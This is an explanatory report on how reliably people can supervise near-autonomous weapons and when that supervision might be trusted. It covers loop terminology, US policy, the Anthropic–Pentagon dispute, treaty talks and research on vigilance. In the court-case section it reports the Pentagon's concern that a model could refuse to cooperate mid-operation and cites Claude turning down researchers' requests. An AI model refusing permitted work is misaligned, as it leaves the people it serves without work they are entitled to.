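# Human supervision of near-autonomous weapons: how reliable it is and how long it will take

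## What it means for a person to supervise a near-autonomous weapon

A near-autonomous weapon can carry out most or all steps of an attack itself, while a person approves the attack, watches it or can stop it. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. The older ones include guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship, where almost anything approaching fast is a threat. Some newer ones search the ground for vehicles, often under radio jamming and sometimes near civilians, where mistakes are easier to make. Armed forces usually respond to concerns about those mistakes by pointing to the human supervisor, but how reassuring that is depends on what the supervisor can do and when.

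### Where a person can stand in an attack

An attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it (for example, as an enemy tank), deciding to attack it, firing, and assessing what the shot hit and whether to shoot again. Software can take over any of these steps. The usual terms for the human role concern the decision to attack and the short time after it.

A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks unless the person, who is watching, stops it. People are out of the loop if the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene in time. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, a weapon with a person in the loop does not attack, but one with a person on the loop does, unless it was designed to hold its fire when the link drops. An operator who has a stop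 button but sees the video too late to use it is in effect out of the loop.

A person can also supervise one step of a weapon's operation but not another. A soldier may approve every strike but see only the objects that software has already found and labelled, so the soldier makes the decision but depends on the machine for all the information behind it. Terms such as "in the loop" therefore apply to a particular weapon, in a particular mode, at a particular step. "Fully autonomous weapon" is even less precise. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2026 contract dispute centred on that phrase, in which the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology in such weapons. Horowitz thought the company's position reasonable but complained that nobody knows what the phrase means.

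### Five kinds of system

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, is the standard example of a person on the loop. As Horowitz describes it, when too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks out the threats and shoots at them. The operator decides to turn this mode on and later to turn it off, but has only seconds to object to any single shot.

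With a fire-and-forget missile, the pilot is in the loop only until launch. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker (the sensor in its nose), detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz points out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, and that nobody supervises the missile after it leaves the aircraft.

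Drones with terminal guidance carry software that steers them over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen, even if the radio link is lost. Ukrainian units adopted it because Russian jamming kept cutting the link between pilots and their drones, often in the final kilometre. This autonomy is modest because the software only carries out a person's choice, but similar hardware can do more. Horowitz also describes a munition that flies to an area, compares what its camera sees with images of Russian tanks, and keeps looking until it finds a match. The two drones may be hard to tell apart from the outside, even though a person chose the specific tank for the first and only the type of target for the second.

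Uncrewed wingman aircraft fly alongside crewed fighters. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an early US version, the Air Force's Skyborg programme, which envisaged cheap autonomous drones that would carry sensors ahead of the fighters and take risks that pilots should not. This is human-machine teaming, in which people and machines divide a task, exchange information and adjust to each other as they work. The pilot sets the task, and mission autonomy software decides how the drone carries it out. The concept does not specify who approves a shot. The pilot might approve each one, or might clear the drone to engage anything hostile in a given block of airspace, and would then be on the loop at best, while also flying a fighter.

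Swarms, which are groups of uncrewed vehicles that divide work among themselves through shared software, are still some way from ordinary use. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone involves three to six people, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The roles are a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides on the strike. Bondar and Mande want software that can direct hundreds or thousands of vehicles at once. With that many vehicles, a person will probably approve a plan and watch it unfold, because approving each attack would take more people than the swarm was supposed to save.

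### Software that only proposes

A decision-support system proposes targets or plans to people but does not fire weapons itself. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS notes that it came out of intelligence and targeting work. US weapons policy does not cover such software because it is not a weapon. Bondar and Mande think this is a mistake. They argue that software that merges sensor feeds, picks targets and times strikes will soon be selecting and engaging targets in the ordinary sense of those words, so the rules should cover any agent that can do this, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

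Their proposal would cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and the software does not itself engage targets so long as a person must act on each suggestion. This legal distinction matters less to the quality of supervision than it seems to, because someone reviewing a list of suggested targets has the same job as someone approving a drone's attack. Both must spot the wrong targets, and the list can be long. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a claim by US Central Command that American forces, with help from AI-assisted systems, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their operation against Iran in early 2026. That is about 42 an hour. We can't work out the minutes of review per target from this rate without knowing how many people shared the work and how much of it they had done beforehand.

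### What US policy requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and whose latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not use terms such as "in the loop". Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a drone that chases one chosen tank is semi-autonomous, while a drone that hunts for tanks is autonomous.

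| Kind of system | Where the person usually stands | Likely class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Fire-and-forget missile | In the loop until launch, out of it afterwards | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone with terminal guidance | In the loop until the target is chosen, often out of it afterwards | Semi-autonomous |
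| Drone that searches an area for a type of target | Out of the loop once the search begins, if it has no working link | Autonomous |
| Uncrewed wingman | Depends on the mode | Semi-autonomous if a person selects every target, otherwise autonomous |
| Swarm | Depends on the mode | Semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets or a discrete group of them, otherwise autonomous |

The missile's place in the table is open to dispute. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, read the American definition as broad enough to include radar-homing missiles that have existed for decades. The directive classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker turns on, so the class depends partly on how people use the missile. Other governments have required far more of a weapon before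 calling it autonomous. Lundgren and Wood cite British doctrine from 2017, since softened, which reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed the defence ministry to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) found no agreed definition in international forums, though Lundgren and Wood report that the UN expert group has since settled on wording close to the American definition.

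The directive's central requirement is that a weapon be designed so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but it does set more specific requirements. The services must test the weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system, and switch functions on and off.

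The directive does not promise a human in the loop, though it is commonly read that way. Nobody has to approve each attack, watch it or be able to recall the weapon. A commander can exercise the required judgment before launch, by deciding where and when to use a weapon whose behaviour the commander understands. Horowitz makes the related point that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons, while separate rules tied to the law of war set the human role in a given decision to use force. The directive also sets no numerical limit on failures. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials must work out the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

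Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed craft against incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of such waivers. Outsiders can check very little of this. When reporters asked in 2023 which weapons had been through the review, officials repeatedly declined to answer, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

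The main rival standard is "meaningful human control", which 42 states backed in a joint statement at the UN talks in September 2025. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, compares it with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the British "appropriate human oversight", and notes that British doctrine also refers to meaningful control. A person can finish exercising "judgment" before the weapon is launched, while "control" suggests longer-lasting influence over the particular attack. A fire-and-forget missile therefore meets the American standard easily, but meets the standard of meaningful human control only on a generous reading. However, "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and neither phrase specifies what error rate would count as failure.

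### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense until 3 September, 90 days later, to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and that people can monitor and correct, but it does not specify what the new directive should require of an operator.

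In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update to the Pentagon's directive as pending. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no reissued directive, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, does not mention one either. A new text might change less than people hope or fear. Breaking Defense found that the 2023 rewrite grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits.

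Congress may act separately. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee had approved its own rules. But the Senate's annual defence bill failed a procedural vote in July, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the full Senate had not returned to it by mid-November.

### Dependable supervision

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", as AP reported. That confidence needs evidence, so supervision counts as dependable here if the operator stops wrong attacks in time, at a rate that someone has measured under realistic conditions. Supervision by an excellent operator does not meet this definition if nobody has tested the operator, or if the only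 test took place in a quiet room with one screen.

The basic sum is short. The residual error rate, the share of attacks that are wrong after human review, is the machine's error rate times the share of errors people miss:

residual error rate = machine error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a hypothetical example, a machine proposes 1,000 attacks, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the errors stops 40 and lets 10 through, which is 1% of all the proposed attacks. If the catch rate falls to 30%, 35 wrong attacks go through, or 3.5%, even though the machine's own error rate hasn't changed.

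A more accurate machine does not necessarily make up for a less alert operator. If the machine errs in 2% of cases and the operator catches 30% of those errors, errors go uncaught in 1.4% of cases, which is still worse than the less accurate machine with the more alert operator. This combination is a worry because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong.

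Operators can also veto correct attacks. Suppose the operator who catches 80% of errors also stops 10% of the 950 correct attacks. That loses 95 good attacks to prevent 40 bad ones. This may be acceptable over a village, but on a ship under missile attack each wrong veto could result in a hit. An operator who vetoed every attack would catch every error but make the weapon useless, so a catch rate means little without the rate of wrong vetoes. Konaev and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of trust: people who trust a capable system too little leave it unused, and people who trust a limited one too much rely on it when they should not.

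The sum also covers only the errors that arise while someone can still act. Suppose the operator who catches 80% of errors is supervising a missile whose seeker locks on to the wrong object in 1% of launches. Nobody can catch those errors, so the total, leaving wrong vetoes aside, roughly doubles from 1% to 2%. Half of the remaining mistakes then come from a step that no person supervises, and more training for the operator would not reduce them.

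### Three dates that people confuse

Questions about when a weapon will be "ready" conflate three dates. The first demonstration is the day a system first performs the task, in a trial or in front of visitors. First fielding is the day a force makes the weapon available for operational use. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments but includes prototypes put to operational use. The third date is when someone has shown that people can supervise the weapon dependably. That finding applies only to a particular version of the weapon within its operating envelope, and new software or a new theatre can invalidate it. The envelope is the set of conditions (targets, terrain, weather, jamming, civilians present) for which testers have tried the weapon and officials have approved it.

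Fielding a weapon does not show that the third date has arrived. The closest thing to a formal check is the American review before fielding, in which officials must verify that controls, doctrine and training have been demonstrated to allow human judgment. Showing that operators can exercise judgment is useful, but it does not measure how often they stop a wrong attack. The semi-autonomous weapons do not go through this review.

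Even the date of first fielding can be unclear. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The first claim may refer to a finished capability and the second to combat experiments.

American plans show how the third date gets left out. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts, to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. This deadline applies to the command itself. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October 2026 letter that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which ones the Pentagon buys in quantity. According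 to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the letter gave no start date for operational testing. To the extent that the Pentagon relies on combat for evidence that people can supervise these weapons, that evidence will come only after the weapons are first used.

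## Four positions on how soon supervision can be trusted

The Pentagon plans to let combat performance help decide which autonomous weapons it buys in quantity, which reflects a belief that people will learn to supervise these weapons mostly by using them. Others want proof from testing before a weapon reaches a unit. The Red Cross and many governments want legal limits on certain uses whatever the tests show. Some military writers expect people to stop approving each attack because combat is becoming too fast for that. Many people hold parts of more than one of these views. Hardly anyone predicts when supervision will be dependable, so the disagreement is mainly about what armed forces should do until then.

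### Field now and improve in use

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, is the most prominent advocate of speed. In January 2026 he called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recounts in an April paper opposing his approach. In April he also told a House committee that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

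The case for moving fast rests on how quickly each side in a war adapts, as Ukraine did when it adopted terminal guidance in response to Russian jamming. A test range can reproduce only the countermeasures an enemy has already used. On this view, a force that waits for complete test results will get accurate answers about conditions that have since changed. Drone makers have a commercial reason to agree, since combat brings them orders and data.

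The other half of the case is competition with rivals. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in Blaze Media (2026) that adversaries are building autonomous weapons and that the United States will field them whether or not the public debate is ever settled. If he is right, a country that holds back will leave its troops to face these weapons with older equipment. Even ARI grants the strongest operational point, that a drone needs some autonomy to continue its mission when an enemy cuts the radio link.

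Pentagon officials do not describe relying on human supervision as a risk. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a new network of AI agents would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

Combat reveals some failures more readily than others, though. A crew learns within seconds that its drone lost the link or missed the target. It may never learn that the truck it hit was carrying civilians, because often nobody can go and look. Wartime use can therefore improve a weapon's hit rate quickly while leaving the operator's catch rate unknown, unless the force investigates a decent sample of its own strikes. Competition from rivals such as China is a reason to field weapons soon, but it does not make American operators any better at noticing wrong targets.

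### Field only as evidence arrives

Many testers, auditors and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) think supervision can become dependable, but only as fast as someone can measure how dependable it is. Auditors also worry that the Pentagon may not have enough staff to oversee the work.

ARI bases its version of the argument on a difference between older and newer software. Air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given action. Newer targeting software learns its rules from examples, and its accuracy can fall sharply when conditions differ from those examples. ARI describes a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. The model would still assign high confidence to its answers, so an operator could not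 tell from the screen which identifications were wrong, and would have very little time to catch errors using other information. ARI concludes that on-the-loop oversight becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions.

It recommends that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard document listing the tests performed, the training data, the known ways the system fails and the uses it suits. It also recommends that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems.

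Five seconds is a very short minimum. If the rule also covered lists of proposed targets, one person could spend five seconds on each and approve 1,000 in about 83 minutes. Central Command claims to have struck that many in its first day against Iran. The rule would usefully stop a machine from firing before anyone could react, but compliance would not show that the person reacted well.

Certification would do more, though ARI's own argument limits how much. If a model's accuracy falls unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, a good result on an American test range is weak evidence of how it will perform in a city on another continent. Commanders would mainly learn from the certificate which conditions the evidence covers, and that would still help them decide whether to switch a weapon on.

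### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

The best-known statement of the evidence-first view came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He was referring to weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement.

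He did not object to such weapons in principle. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were vital to the defence of democracy and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, but he argued that the necessary reliability and guardrails did not exist yet. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

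Amodei's claim is narrower than much of the debate about it implied. It concerns large general-purpose models, while a drone's terminal guidance can run on a much smaller program that only has to recognise and follow an object. He gave no error rate and no threshold that would change his mind. Anthropic did not object to every use close to an attack. Bloomberg reported that the company's tools were used in US operations against Iran. Anthropic objected to removing the person, which leaves open how well the person was checking.

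The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth ordered that wording into contracts in January, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a firm's products out of its contracts, and made the designation formal on 3 March. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* repeated the company's point about reliability, said the government had historically reserved the label for US adversaries, and promised to sue.

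Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid and also an unconstitutional act of retaliation for the company's public statements, according to a law firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation by 2–1, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Both rulings can stand, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person".

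The Pentagon's argument in Washington was also about reliability. It told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges found this concern reasonable, citing an agency where Claude had turned down researchers' requests and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic was worried about attacks that should not happen, while the Pentagon was worried about software that would not act when it should. A human operator can make the same two kinds of error, by approving a wrong attack or vetoing a correct one. Neither ruling settled how often frontier models make either error.

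Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former senior officials, who think the decision will discourage developers from building in safeguards. On 18 November the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

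### Set legal limits now

Amodei's objection would no longer apply once the models became good enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation most closely associated with the Geneva Conventions, thinks they may never be good enough for some uses, and that governments should rule those uses out before the weapons spread further.

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), the ICRC argues that someone who activates an autonomous weapon will probably not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. A supervisor in that position has little to check. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. It says explicitly that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, and it would allow the rest under limits on the type of target, the area,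 the duration and the scale of use.

The argument about people is harder to answer with better software. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, gave an example in an AFP interview published in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. After someone activates a weapon but before it fires, a soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects that soldier. A machine may not notice the change, and no person will notice it either if nobody is watching at that point.

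An object's legal status can also change between a weapon's activation and its attack. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it stops being one when it returns to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are much less likely to become protected in that time.

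Part of the case for banning weapons that target people does not depend on error rates. Gisel objects that such weapons reduce people to data that sensors capture and algorithms analyse. Even 99.9% accuracy in picking the right person will not change the mind of someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person. For everyone else, the case for the ban depends on the claim that software, and the people supervising it, will keep failing to notice when someone has surrendered or is injured.

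Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, wants similar prohibitions. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, responded to the objection that the major powers will stay out. She told Common Dreams that major powers eventually followed the norms created by the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, even though some had opposed them. The ICRC prefers the precedent of the ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed before those weapons were widely used.

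The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker precedent than it looks because autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC's own paper, are already here and spreading fast. Armies had barely started to use blinding lasers when they gave them up, whereas some armies now consider autonomous weapons essential. The comparison works better for autonomous weapons that target people than for those that defend ships or attack tanks. That may explain which weapons the ICRC wants to ban outright.

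### What the Geneva conference decided

The main forum for such rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

According to a UN transcript, an expert group under the convention adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, ending three years of work. The July draft of that report would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also have required human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC thought the draft strong enough to start negotiations but regretted that it did not ban weapons that target people or restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature.

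The next step was to turn this text into a mandate. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described two proposals from October. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution on the subject. The ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

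The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The United States also opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties gave the expert group two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument.

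The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the group is to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, with a binding protocol as one of the options. Anews also reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and insisted that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told a UN Security Council debate that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

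Both reactions make sense, but in 2028 experts are due only to recommend a legal form, and a single government can still block a binding one. Even a protocol that every party endorsed would bind only the states that then accepted it. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, so American units could be using new weapons before the experts make their recommendation. Governments that lose patience could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They would probably get a stronger text but lose some of the countries that build the most weapons.

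### Give up approval of each attack

Supporters of a treaty want to keep people in control of attacks. An opposing group thinks human control will become impossible in some kinds of combat, and that armed forces should decide in advance how to manage without it.

The clearest official sign of this thinking is the US military's joint targeting doctrine, its manual for choosing targets. The Pentagon approved a revised edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg described it in June after reviewing a copy. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", that is, from in the loop to on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force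 to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The wording is conditional, and the chapter is a forecast that does not authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns about relying too much on AI output without human oversight, about moral and legal dilemmas, and about treating automation as a replacement for human thinking. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That seems hard to reconcile with the current use of the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, though the official may not have counted older, rule-based software as AI.

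Thibeau offers the best answer to the worry that a machine would then act without human judgment. In his view, the commander exercises that judgment earlier, when setting the rules. American air-defence crews and ground units already work under one of three orders. "Weapons hold" means they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets them engage targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Soldiers under the last two orders do not ask permission for every shot. Thibeau argues that if the public trusts commanders to give these orders to people, it can trust them to give the same orders to machines, and that the commander remains accountable for what follows.

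He would also match the order to the surroundings. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, he expects large and obvious naval targets, few civilian ships and missiles that arrive faster than anyone can react, so a permissive order is defensible. In the centre of Tehran he would still require weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack. The Taiwan Strait example assumes that merchant ships have already left, and in peacetime the strait is among the world's busiest shipping lanes.

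The analogy is imperfect because these orders specify what a unit may shoot at but do not identify the target. When a crew works under weapons tight, trained people identify it. When a machine does, "positively identified as hostile" means that its software has labelled the object hostile, and the commander's order does nothing to correct a wrong label. The problem is worse under weapons free, because the order would permit an attack on a ferry that the software failed to recognise, even though the law of war would not. A commander can set a sensible order for a machine only by knowing how often it mislabels things in those surroundings, so test results are again needed. The safeguard is also only as strict as the orders commanders choose to give, and Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", as Common Dreams notes.

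The argument that human approval is too slow is strongest in defence. A missile a few seconds from a ship leaves no time for a person to approve the response, and waiting could sink the ship. An attacker usually has more choice about timing. A parked launcher may drive off in ten minutes, but that still leaves a person time to look at an image of it. Much of the case for dropping approval in offensive operations rests instead on the prospect of having more weapons and targets than people can review.

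Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that humans should keep making the decisions in ground combat. In August 2009 he led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos believes AI that merged sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he also believes that no amount of data will let a machine judge intent as a person does in streets full of rubble and civilians. His story could equally support the other side, since an experienced officer with good information still got it wrong. Human approval has an error rate too, and a fair comparison would need both that rate and the machine's.

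### Where the positions overlap

The four camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Almost everyone accepts automatic defence against missiles at sea. Gisel considers its risks relatively limited, ARI would exempt urgent defensive systems from its five-second rule, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts them from its senior review. Thibeau, Ramos and the ICRC also agree that a person should decide before a weapon attacks people in a crowded city.

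Amodei shares the Pentagon's view that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. There is also agreement across camps on method. The ICRC wants any treaty to require realistic testing, ARI wants procurement law to require it, and the existing American directive already does.

Most of the disagreement concerns the cases in between, especially weapons that search an area on land for vehicles or radars. The ICRC's proposals would permit even these weapons to attack tanks and military radars, within limits. But Gisel worries about munitions that dive onto radars located on infrastructure that civilians also use. The dispute is over how large an area such a weapon may search, for how long, and whether a person must look at the target before it strikes.

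### Six questions of fact

The camps disagree partly on moral questions, which evidence will not settle. The rest of their disagreement is over six questions that evidence could at least partly answer.

1. Do people catch a machine's errors in time? ARI expects them to become rubber stamps under pressure. The Pentagon's assurances about a human in the loop are worth little unless that human notices mistakes. A high catch rate, measured in realistic conditions, would weaken the case for giving up approval and also part of the case for a treaty.

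2. How many weapons can one person supervise? Plans for swarms assume a large number. If the real number is small, armed forces will need far more operators than they expect, or they will have to stop approving individual attacks.

3. What can testing prove before a weapon is fielded? Certification is a good plan if results from a test range carry over to a new theatre. If they often don't, the Pentagon has a stronger argument for learning in combat, but so does the ICRC for banning weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

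4. What has combat shown so far? Those who would field now expect supervision to improve with use. Several years of war in Ukraine should have produced some sign of this, provided that someone recorded the mistakes as well as the hits.

5. Do schedules hold? A weapon that arrives three years late gives testers and diplomats time that nobody planned to give them. One that arrives on time may reach units before either group has finished.

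6. What does it cost to plan on the wrong date? A force that trusts supervision too early risks killing civilians and its own troops. One that waits too long may lose people whom the weapon would have protected, and the answer probably differs between a ship's missile defence and a drone hunting for vehicles near a village.

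## Whether people catch a machine's errors in time

People catch many of a machine's errors when the errors are fairly common, the screen shows enough to expose them and there is time to look. With a near-autonomous weapon, at least one of these conditions is usually missing. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the radar watches of the Second World War, so people's weaknesses at it are well known. Few of the experiments involved weapons, though, and there appears to be no public measurement of how often the operators of a fielded weapon catch its errors.

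### How a supervisor's attention fails

The oldest finding is that people doing dull monitoring work miss more as time passes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force cadets to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that, although the task had not become harder. Watching for something that seldom happens is tiring. A weapons console is more interesting to watch than Mackworth's dial, but its crew may wait weeks for a fault.

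People who only watch also lose track of the situation. A pilot who flies a drone by hand knows where it is because they steered it there. When software does the flying, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the machine has been doing, decide how to respond and act. Working out what the machine has been doing can take up most of the available time. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested this with simulated driving decisions in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People who had left the decisions to an expert system understood the situation less well than people who had made the decisions themselves, and they were slower to decide once the system failed.

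Automation bias can affect even an alert person with a good grasp of the situation. People either fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using students on a simulated flight task. When the automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

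### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to check

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People learn that most images contain no tool, so they stop looking sooner.

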